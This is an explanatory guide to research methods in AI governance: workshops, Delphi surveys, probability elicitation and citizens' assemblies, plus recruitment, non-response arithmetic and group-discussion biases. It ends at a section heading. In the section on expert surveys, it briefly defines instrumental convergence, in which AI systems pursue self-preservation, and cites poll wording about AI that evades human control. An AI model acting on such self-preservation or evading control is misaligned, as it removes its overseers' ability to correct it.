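# Workshops, expert elicitation and public deliberation as research methods in AI governance

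## What the methods are and what each can show

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of what researchers in the field report comes from asking people. They hold workshops, where they bring specialists together for a day and write up the discussion. They also use expert elicitation, for example by sending a questionnaire to several hundred experts and publishing the average answer. In public deliberation, universities, governments and companies invite ordinary residents to study a question about AI and recommend an answer. These methods differ in history and in what they can establish, so a reader who sees "experts believe" or "the public wants" has reason to ask how the claim was reached.

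### The family of methods

A convening is a meeting of one or more days where invited participants hold discussions to produce findings or recommendations. A workshop is a smaller version, in which perhaps twenty people spend a day or less on questions the organisers have prepared. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance discussed how to quantify the risks of advanced AI.

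A multi-day convening is usually larger and often works towards a joint text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one held on 18 and 19 May 2026 with more than 100 people from 13 countries. The organisers sent all participants a draft and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments.

In an expert interview, a researcher questions one person at a time, usually working from a list of topics but free to follow up on unexpected answers. Interviews suit matters that people will not discuss in front of colleagues or competitors, such as how a company decides that a model is safe enough to sell. The experts never hear one another, so only the interviewer can challenge a weak answer.

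Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. One form is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds. Each expert sees the group's answers and reasons and may then revise their own answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 finished. They wanted the experts to learn from each other's reasoning without deferring to the most eminent.

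In a probability elicitation, experts answer with numbers, either the chance that an event happens by a certain date or a range within which some quantity lies. This method can overlap with a Delphi study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used a modified Delphi process called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval around it. Aggregation means combining several people's judgements into one.

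Citizens' deliberation involves people who will live with the outcome of a decision rather than experts on the subject. Organisers usually convene a mini-public, a group of citizens selected by lottery to resemble a population, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from citizens' assemblies, with about 100 members over about 20 days, to citizens' councils, often with just 15 members for a day or two. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains 20 proposals from an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland. In a deliberative poll, the organisers also survey participants before and after the discussion. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered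 the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law in October 2025, and the organisers compared the results with control groups.

A method's name is a poor guide to what it involves. The "stakeholder assembly" in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* was closer to a convening than to a mini-public. It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for one day in spring 2026.

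Online collective input, also called a collective intelligence process, gathers and combines many people's statements, votes or estimates. Some organisers use Polis, open-source software that finds clusters of agreement across large groups. The ninth round of Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project runs, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and its organisers warn readers not to treat it as a nationally representative poll. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that exchange between participants typically becomes shallower as their number rises, although AI tools that summarise contributions may reduce this effect.

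### Why AI governance relies on judgement

Nobody can test a model of the catastrophes that most worry AI researchers against past cases, the way an insurer can test a flood model against past floods, because these catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Near misses might serve as a substitute, but the records of them are poor.

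Tests of AI systems provide only part of the evidence needed to judge risk. A benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, measures whether a system can do something, but harm also depends on who wants to misuse the system, how well the targets defend themselves and what else an attacker needs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. For example, a benchmark may establish that a model can break into a practice network, but someone must still judge how many more hospitals would lose their data to criminals as a result.

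Policymakers often have to decide before the data exist. The same safety report calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Law adds to the demand. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define what these are.

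Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations, but they add that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data. A panel can interpret thin evidence and make its assumptions visible, but it cannot supply the missing observations. Forty people may produce a precise median while all relying on the same three or four public facts.

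### Four kinds of claim

A study using any of these methods may claim that a consideration exists, that a group holds a view, that a statement of fact or a forecast is probably correct, or that a choice is legitimate. These claims need very different evidence. An example is the question of whether governments should restrict the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

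**One person with a sound argument can establish that a consideration exists.** In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. They also note benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. The validity of each point does not depend on how many specialists accept it. A workshop or a set of interviews is enough to identify such considerations, provided it includes people who know different things, such as a virologist, a university researcher who adapts open models, a security engineer and a trade lawyer. Selecting people for their knowledge or position, rather than at random, is called purposive sampling. The resulting list does not rank the considerations, and it may omit some because no participant knew of them.

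Whether a study can show that **a group holds a view** depends on who answered and what the researchers asked. Representativeness, meaning how closely the participants match the population they are taken to speak for, matters for this claim, though it did not for the list of considerations. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They had to pick one of two positions, and the description of the standards mentioned bioweapons and systems that evade human control. Different wording might have changed the margins, which researchers call a framing effect. The results also don't show that voters want closed weights. To learn what voters think about open models, a pollster would have to ask a good sample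 of them about open models specifically. To learn what AI experts think, a researcher would need a survey or a Delphi study and a defensible account of who counts as an expert.

**Showing that a factual claim or forecast is probably true** requires participants with relevant knowledge, forecasting skill or both. They don't need to resemble the public. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase would mean about 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people.

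According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also expected risk to fall back close to the baseline if governments required closed weights, protections against misuse, and customer and order screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The forecast covers these measures together, so advocates of closed weights cannot attribute the whole reduction to that measure alone.

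Forecasts have an advantage over the other claims because events can prove them wrong. Researchers can therefore measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Rare epidemics provide few outcomes to score, so researchers look for questions that will be resolved sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast the result of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, which is encouraging but does not show that the estimates are accurate.

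**A choice is legitimate.** Even if everyone accepted the figure of 1,200 expected deaths, someone would still have to weigh it against the benefits of open models to a laboratory in a poor country, and against the power that closed models leave with a few companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make the general point that two decision-makers may accept identical forecasts and choose differently, because they value the outcomes differently or face different constraints. A choice is legitimate when the people who must live with it, including those who would have chosen otherwise, have good reason to accept it, and expertise does not give them that reason.

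A mini-public can have some authority because its members are drawn fairly from those affected and hear the evidence before they answer. That authority is limited, since the citizens who were not selected never agreed to let the members speak for them, and governments are often free to reject the advice. The blogger Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general commitment to deliberative democracy is not enough, and that one must examine where assemblies are well suited. On the release of open-weight models, an assembly could reasonably say which trade-offs are acceptable and who should bear the consequences of a mistake, but its estimate of the chance of a resulting epidemic would deserve little attention.

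Studies shift from one kind of claim to another, sometimes within a few pages. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues explain in a note that such figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so the figures describe what the panel thinks. But in their discussion they compare the 10% with the levels of risk that regulators tolerate and conclude that society needs to do much more. That conclusion depends on the figure being a good forecast and on a judgement about how much risk people ought to bear. Elsewhere they distinguish well between questions of fact and questions of value. They note that experts who differ over who is vulnerable to a risk disagree mainly about facts, while experts who differ over who is responsible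 for it disagree mainly about values, which more data would not resolve.

### Where the methods come from

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 account of the method.

The nuclear industry showed how to estimate a large risk by combining many smaller estimates. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them through a logical tree. Lorenz and Fritz recount that regulators later had several hundred experts estimate hundreds of quantities over several years for NUREG-1150, a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants. AI researchers have borrowed the technique, but it worked for reactors partly because engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor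 may fail. Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can yet draw up such a list for a system that performs many tasks in open-ended settings.

Citizens' panels are the oldest of these methods. Athenian democracy gave decisions to citizens chosen by lot, and Kyi and colleagues say the idea regained favour in the 2010s, with prominent cases including the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion and the French convention on climate change. One argument for panels from democratic theory is that a hundred people can study a question far more closely than a whole electorate can. Another is that sortition, a lottery that organisers usually balance on traits such as age, sex and region, gives each part of the population its share of seats, whereas some groups vote much less than others in elections.

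### Choosing a method

The ranges for mini-publics below follow Kyi and colleagues, and the time for a Delphi study is the usual figure Lorenz and Fritz give for three rounds. The other figures are rough guides, and some studies fall outside them.

| Purpose | Method | Typical group size | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find considerations, open problems and points of dispute | Workshop | 15 to 40 | A day or less, plus preparation and writing | Organisers decide who attends and what enters the record |
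| Agree on priorities or a joint text | Multi-day convening | 30 to 100 or more | Two to five days, plus months of drafting | Vague wording can hide disagreement |
| Learn how people in a certain position reason, or what happens inside an organisation | Expert interviews | 10 to 40, one at a time | About an hour each; weeks or months in all | Experts do not test each other's answers |
| Map agreement and disagreement among experts | Delphi study | A dozen to a few hundred | Three to four months | Experts drop out, and those who stay may converge without new evidence |
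| Estimate a probability or quantity | Probability elicitation | 5 to 70; several hundred in the largest studies | Days to months; years in the largest studies | Answers are sensitive to wording and, for rare events, hard to check |
| Give a choice between values a claim to legitimacy | Mini-public | 30 to 200; about 15 for a citizens' council | One or two days to about 20 days | High cost, and authorities may ignore the advice |
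| Gather views from many people in many places | Online collective input | Several hundred to many thousands | Minutes to an hour each; weeks in all | Shallow exchange, and participants may match no defined population |

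## Choosing the participants

Study organisers select the members of mini-publics by lot. For workshops, interviews and expert surveys, they choose people for what they know or where they work, and that choice can shape the findings as much as the questions do.

### Building an expert group

The first step is to list what someone would need to know to answer the research question. Suppose a health ministry wants to find out whether language models could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. A professor of machine learning may have none of the relevant knowledge. The ministry needs virologists who know where beginners fail in the laboratory, people who test language models, and terrorism specialists who can say who would try.

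The organisers then draw a grid of fields, sectors and regions and look for people to fill each cell. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI in biosurveillance, the monitoring of populations for disease outbreaks. Its organisers noted what they expected each category of expert to contribute. Virologists, geneticists and bioinformaticians would explain what current tools can do, while AI security analysts and terrorism specialists would describe threats and the motives of attackers. The organisers split the participants into groups of four or five and tried to put someone from every category in each. Without this step, a workshop with a balanced set of participants could still put all its biologists in one group.

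A recruitment grid balances participants only on the traits the organisers include. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a workshop on the semiconductor industry with five participants from academia, nine from industry and four from policy. The paper acknowledges that most of the 18 were based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe and that few were women. The grid had no cell for East Asia, where most advanced chips are made.

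Adding more people with the same expertise helps less and less. *FAIR+S* (2026), an expert evaluation of a framework for research data and software, cites work showing that the reliability of combined judgements improves little beyond a moderate panel size. A workshop that already has six security engineers would usually gain more from adding its first labour economist than a seventh engineer.

Organisers should also record who declined, not only how many people took part. *Sample characteristics*, which documents an expert survey in five countries, is a good model. It lists 96 complete interviews, 102 partial ones, 49 refusals or break-offs, 355 people who never explicitly refused and 20 other cases. The response rate of 31.8% includes the partial interviews, so fewer than half of the people it counts as respondents completed the interview.

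### Who counts as an AI expert

Studies that report the views of "experts" use very different criteria for choosing them. In the Delphi study of AI risks described above, Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, and recruited 339 highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about AI systems that might have experiences, the researchers found few specialists because the field hardly exists. Of the 67 people they recruited, 18 were researchers in that field. Most of the others came from neighbouring fields such as AI policy and philosophy, and four selected "no specific expertise".

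In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how much machine-learning experts know about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from safety research. Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. But 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. And 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

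Respondents' views varied with their knowledge of AI safety concepts. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to expect future AI to be a tool without goals of its own (29% versus 41%). Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals.

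Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The survey cannot establish this, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that literature. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and opinions hardly changed. This result does not support the explanation, though a short text is a weak test. The comparison between professions is even less reliable, because most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work, and their average scores are consistent with a group of only seven people. The safety researchers also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, so a lack of knowledge could be used to explain either group's views.

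Someone who trains language models may know little about how epidemics spread, how courts assign liability or why firms replace staff, while an epidemiologist, a judge or a labour economist may have no idea what next year's models will do. One remedy is to ask people only about what they know. Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they said they understood, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. However, people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

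On some questions, the mix of professions matters little. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Their questions concerned AI progress and adoption, whereas Field asked about catastrophe and control. Agreement across professions did not make the forecasts accurate. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to an October 2026 review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd.

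### Ways to recruit

Inviting people from a defined list, such as the members of a professional body or the authors at a conference, lets researchers count how many did not answer. The list's bias depends on how it was compiled. A ranking by citations favours older academics, and a conference list omits people who work on AI but do not publish.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

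| Group | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |

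The overall mean was 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the conference groups. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, which they believe is why a larger share of the participants replied. If each group had counted equally, the mean would have been 14%. The overall mean mostly reflects the views of conference participants, but a reader who saw it alone might take it for the opinion of the AI profession.

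**Purposive invitation** lets organisers fill every cell of the grid, but they can invite only people they have heard of and may prefer those who are pleasant to work with. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recruited its 14 participants through individual outreach and professional networks. Written criteria make the selection easier to check. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) chose 19 people by seniority, type of institution and region, and states that the group is not a representative sample.

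**Nomination by colleagues**, or snowball sampling, reaches people the organisers do not know, especially in small or closed fields. However, the people it recruits resemble those it started with. For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), the researchers began with their personal networks and asked interviewees for referrals, and most of the experts they recruited were based in the United States.

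AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work in separate circles. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. People may nominate colleagues they have never written a paper with, but a snowball sample that starts among safety researchers could easily miss most of the people who study discrimination by algorithms. Organisers can start from several circles at once, or ask each person to name someone who disagrees with them.

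Nominations can also widen a list. For *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), a steering committee helped draw up a list of 88 people, and a nomination form added only 12. Most of the 75 who registered were still based in the United States.

**Self-nomination** reaches people whom neither the organisers nor their friends would think of, but it favours those with free time, confidence and strong feelings about the subject. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 specialists about the use of research on human participants in AI safety and ethics, then interviewed 17 who opted in. The paper warns that these volunteers were probably already engaged in such research, so they had reason to think well of it.

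Organisers can partly correct for bias in who volunteers by choosing among the applicants. An open call for the UN's scientific panel on AI drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN appointed 40 of the applicants, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality.

### People who do not answer

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 experts, 200 reply, and 120 of those (60%) support a licence requirement for advanced AI. Support among all those invited could be as low as 12% (120 of 1,000) if none of the 800 who didn't reply support the requirement, or as high as 92% (920 of 1,000) if they all do. Researchers can't narrow that range without making an assumption about the views of those who didn't reply.

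If a share *r* of those invited reply and a share *p* of the replies favour something, support among everyone invited lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of that range is 1 − *r*, the share who did not reply, so inviting 10,000 people instead of 1,000 would not narrow it if the response rate stayed at 20%. The usual margin of error, about seven points for 200 replies, allows only for chance in drawing a random sample, not for non-response.

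A careful author can narrow the range by making an assumption about the people who did not reply, and stating it. If their support for licences is within 20 points of the 60% among those who replied, overall support lies between 44% and 76%. A reader can also calculate that more than 47.5% of those who did not reply would have to favour licences for there to be majority support among everyone invited. Whether that is plausible depends on why they did not reply.

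A response rate of 20% is realistic. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The same calculation can be applied to averages. Of the 100 most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29 replied, and their mean answer was 8%. The mean for all 100 could have been anywhere from about 2%, if the other 71 had all answered 0%, to about 73%, if they had all answered 100%. For participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% of whom responded, the range is about 16% to 51%.

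Researchers can look for evidence about the people who did not respond to a survey. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, which produced three more replies. They found no sign that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but acknowledged that three replies were too few to settle the question. People who reject a survey's premise also tend to be missing from its results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered all talk of imminent superintelligence misguided.

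Researchers can also compare the traits of people who reply with those of people who don't. In *Who are Our Experts?*, Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) compared age, sex, academic position and discipline for a survey on trials held after armed conflicts, and found that non-response left certain groups under-represented. Researchers can give extra weight to replies from such groups, but this helps only if the members who replied think like those who didn't.

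### Participants with a stake

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders cannot look up, such as how an unreleased model behaves or which safeguards failed in testing. Many also own shares in their employer, have signed confidentiality agreements and hope for promotion. A good workshop report therefore separates their descriptions of how a company works, where their knowledge is most useful, from their judgments about whether it should face a new rule, where their ties to the company matter most.

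Having a stake in AI does not always change a participant's answers. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, industry staff made much the same forecasts as other experts, while the leaders of the most advanced AI companies publicly predicted far faster progress. People outside industry also have interests. A safety researcher's next grant may depend on a funder's fear of catastrophe, and a civil servant may hesitate to criticise a minister's bill.

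Organisers can exclude people with a stake, make them declare it or conceal who gave which answer. Members of the scientific panel that advises on enforcement of the EU's AI Act may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, during their term. The UN panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Saeri and colleagues, whose experts included nine who worked at frontier AI companies, used anonymous answers and aggregate results to limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity may make people more candid, but it does not reduce the influence of an interest that many participants share. If there are enough participants, researchers can publish the results with and without company staff to show whether including them changes the findings.

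### Missing regions

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave a region, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe. Only 17 were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Two people are too few to represent experts in Africa, even with statistical adjustment, so a study like this cannot show whether they see the risks differently.

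A workshop that collects considerations can miss some if its participants come from too few places. A group from Washington, London and Brussels may not think to ask how a model performs in Hausa or Quechua, or what a government can demand of a company with no office in its country. Travel costs are part of the problem. A grant funded travel support for about a third of the participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, and without such help a meeting in the United States selects for people whose employers can pay.

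The UN's open call suggests there is no lack of candidates. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the UN's panel has members from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Mexico and Pakistan. They serve in a personal capacity, so it would be a mistake to treat one Senegalese scientist's opinion as Senegal's.

### A narrow group or a broad one

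Some organisers choose a narrow group. Specialists who share a vocabulary can skip introductions and reach the hard part of a problem within an hour. They may also admit to a dozen trusted peers failures that they would hide from journalists or competitors. A small group is also quicker to assemble. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, called for people as specialised in advanced AI as possible. It argued that earlier European groups of AI generalists had produced mixed results because their members were often far from the technical work.

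A broad group is more likely to notice what specialists take for granted, and its agreement means more because its members had more reasons to disagree. The group may also carry more weight with the people a recommendation affects. But researchers who plan for a broad group may still end up with a narrow one. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round Delphi study of 29 European experts, sought a mixed panel to bring out disagreement. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, and the paper notes this as a caveat for certain questions.

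The European Commission has set up a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on technical matters such as systemic risks, and a separate Advisory Forum to gather views from industry, civil society and academia, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*. Even the expert panel is designed to have some breadth, with at least one member from every EU country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

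A 2025 workshop illustrates the drawbacks of a narrow group. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a discussion among 13 people in the United Kingdom about AI systems that form lasting relationships with their users. Five were senior university researchers, four worked for regulators, and four came from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. The organisers kept the group small to allow in-depth discussion. Participants raised concerns that AI could exploit emotional data, that people could gradually hand over decisions to it, and that social skills could decline. They agreed that surveys, interviews and randomised trials are not enough to study such effects.

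The workshop participants rarely disagreed, though one dispute was over whether AI might strengthen critical thinking rather than weaken it. Pi and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the agreement. Participants were asked for general challenges, which are easier to agree on than predictions of specific harms. Most of them also worked on AI safety or critical theory about AI, and few were building AI tools.

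If the task produced the agreement, a group of product designers might have drawn up much the same list. If the participants' shared background produced it, the designers might have disputed several items or added benefits that nobody mentioned. One workshop is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but another organiser could test them by giving the same prompts to people who build these systems. Until someone does, the list is useful as a set of concerns to investigate, but the agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

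## Running a workshop or a multi-day convening

Even in a well-chosen group, people can leave much of what they know unsaid, because people in meetings tend to talk about what everyone already knows and to agree with whoever spoke first or ranks highest. Most of the procedures in a good workshop are meant to counter these habits.

### What goes wrong in group discussion

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When all four students read the complete profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each student saw all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and no two students saw the same good ones. Each group still had all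 the information it needed to see that A was best, and the instructions warned students that others in the group might have read different information. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. In the groups whose partial profiles favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Afterwards, the students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but no more of the bad points. Across the experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who had started with the most supporters or tied for the most. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a choice like this, where people can identify the best option only by combining their facts.

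A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention it. If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 76% for a fact that four people know and 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

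Later studies found the same pattern. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 of them, and according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of talk about unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

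These experiments do not show how often real workshops fail, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead. Many workshops also have no single right answer. But organisers invite a virologist, a lawyer and a security engineer because each knows things the others do not, and discussion tends to leave those things out.

Deference causes other failures, which Bang and Frith (2017) review in *Making better decisions in groups*. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and participants who answered after them agreed about 40% of the time. When the question is harder, agreeing can even be reasonable. Someone who is unsure whether an AI system could disable a power grid may treat the first speaker's confident "yes" as evidence, and the next person then hears two people agree. A whole room can reach consensus this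 way based on one person's opinion. Rank makes the problem worse. Bang and Frith mention plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior staff kept quiet about valid concerns or senior colleagues ignored them.

Discussion can also improve people's answers. Only 10% to 20% of people solve a well-known logic puzzle alone, compared with about 70% of groups. Bang and Frith explain that argument lets people examine the evidence behind an opinion, so they rely less on how confident the speaker sounds. Organisers should therefore keep the discussion but ask each participant for their view before it starts.

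### Before the meeting

Organisers should first decide what the workshop will produce. Suppose a hospital regulator wants to know what could go wrong if AI agents ordered medicines for wards. If it wants a list of possible failures, participants need time to think of unusual ones but don't have to rate them. If it wants the five most urgent failures, participants need a scale and a shared understanding of "urgent". If it wants a draft guideline, someone has to write text and the others need time to revise it. The pilot in *Violet Teaming in Practice* used open-ended scenarios and no scoring because its organisers wanted a wide range of ideas about AI in disease surveillance.

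The pre-reading should give everyone the basic facts. For the regulator, this might be four pages on how wards order medicines now and what current AI agents can do. Without it, specialists spend the morning explaining their fields to each other. The violet teaming organisers found that conversations sometimes went off topic or stayed abstract for this reason, and recommended better background material or an introductory session.

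Many organisers also send a starting list of ideas, which saves time but can limit what participants propose. Someone who receives 30 possible failures, sorted under "software", "data" and "staff", will probably comment on those 30 and may never think about the company that delivers the medicines. The people who wrote the list have then decided much of the outcome before the workshop starts. Organisers can avoid this by asking participants for their own ideas before showing them the list.

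Asking early also gives participants time to recall what they know. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog summary of a 2004 research review, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

### Collecting and discussing ideas

At the meeting, participants should write before they talk. In the semiconductor workshop described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, each participant filled in a personal brainstorming sheet and then presented their points to a small group. A hospital pharmacist who has written down that nurses routinely click past safety alerts is more likely to say so, even if a famous AI researcher has just talked about cyberattacks for five minutes.

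The nominal group technique turns this into a fixed procedure. Its name comes from the fact that, for part of the time, participants work alone and are a group in name only. It usually has four steps:

1. Everyone silently writes down answers to a single question.
2. The facilitator goes round the room and takes one idea from each person at a time, without discussion, until nobody has any left.
3. The group goes through the list to clarify the ideas and discuss them.
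4. Each person privately picks and ranks the most important ones, and the facilitator adds up the results. Some versions then discuss the result and vote again.

The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a consultancy's advice for managers, recommends the technique because it collects independent input and protects each person's time to speak. Going round the room also gets points that sound minor onto the list before anyone can dismiss them. The technique works best for one narrow question and a small group. If 20 people each had three ideas and spent a minute on each, going round the room would take an hour by itself.

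Larger workshops split into small groups, because in an hour-long discussion 20 people have an average of three minutes each to speak, while five people have 12. Studies of hidden profiles also found that larger groups spent a greater share of their discussion on facts that everyone already had. Each small group should include different kinds of expertise, as the violet teaming organisers tried to ensure with their groups of four or five. If organisers want frank answers, they should also place people in different groups from their bosses, and companies in different groups from the officials who regulate them.

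A facilitator can help draw out knowledge that only one participant has. Bang and Frith suggest appointing someone who knows everyone's expertise and can prompt the right person to speak. *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, which concerns panels that assess doctors in training, advises leaders to structure the discussion and avoid reaching agreement too soon. The facilitator might invite the most junior person to speak first, ask a pharmacist directly what the engineers have missed, and keep their own opinion to themselves.

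Disagreement within a group may not bring out hidden facts. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that split their members between candidates B and C, expecting the conflict to make them consider A, the best candidate, more carefully. These groups chose A no more often than the others. All seven groups that chose A despite partial information had at least two members who had favoured A from the start. A lone dissenter may therefore need the facilitator's help to be heard.

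### Rating, discussing and rating again

If the workshop is to produce a ranking, participants should first rate the ideas privately. The facilitator then shows the spread of ratings without names, and the group spends its time on the ideas it disagrees about most. Two ideas might both average 3 on a five-point scale, one because everybody gave it a 3 and the other because half gave it a 1 and half a 5. The first needs little discussion, but for the second, the group needs to find out whether its members know different facts, care about different things or interpreted the idea differently.

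After the discussion, participants rate the ideas again, still in private, so that what they learned from each other can affect the result. Organisers should publish both sets of ratings and ask people who changed their minds to write down why. If ten people moved towards the pharmacist's view because the pharmacist told them how often nurses override alerts, the new rating is better supported than the old one, but it is less well supported if they moved because the chief medical officer seemed impatient.

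### Writing up the results
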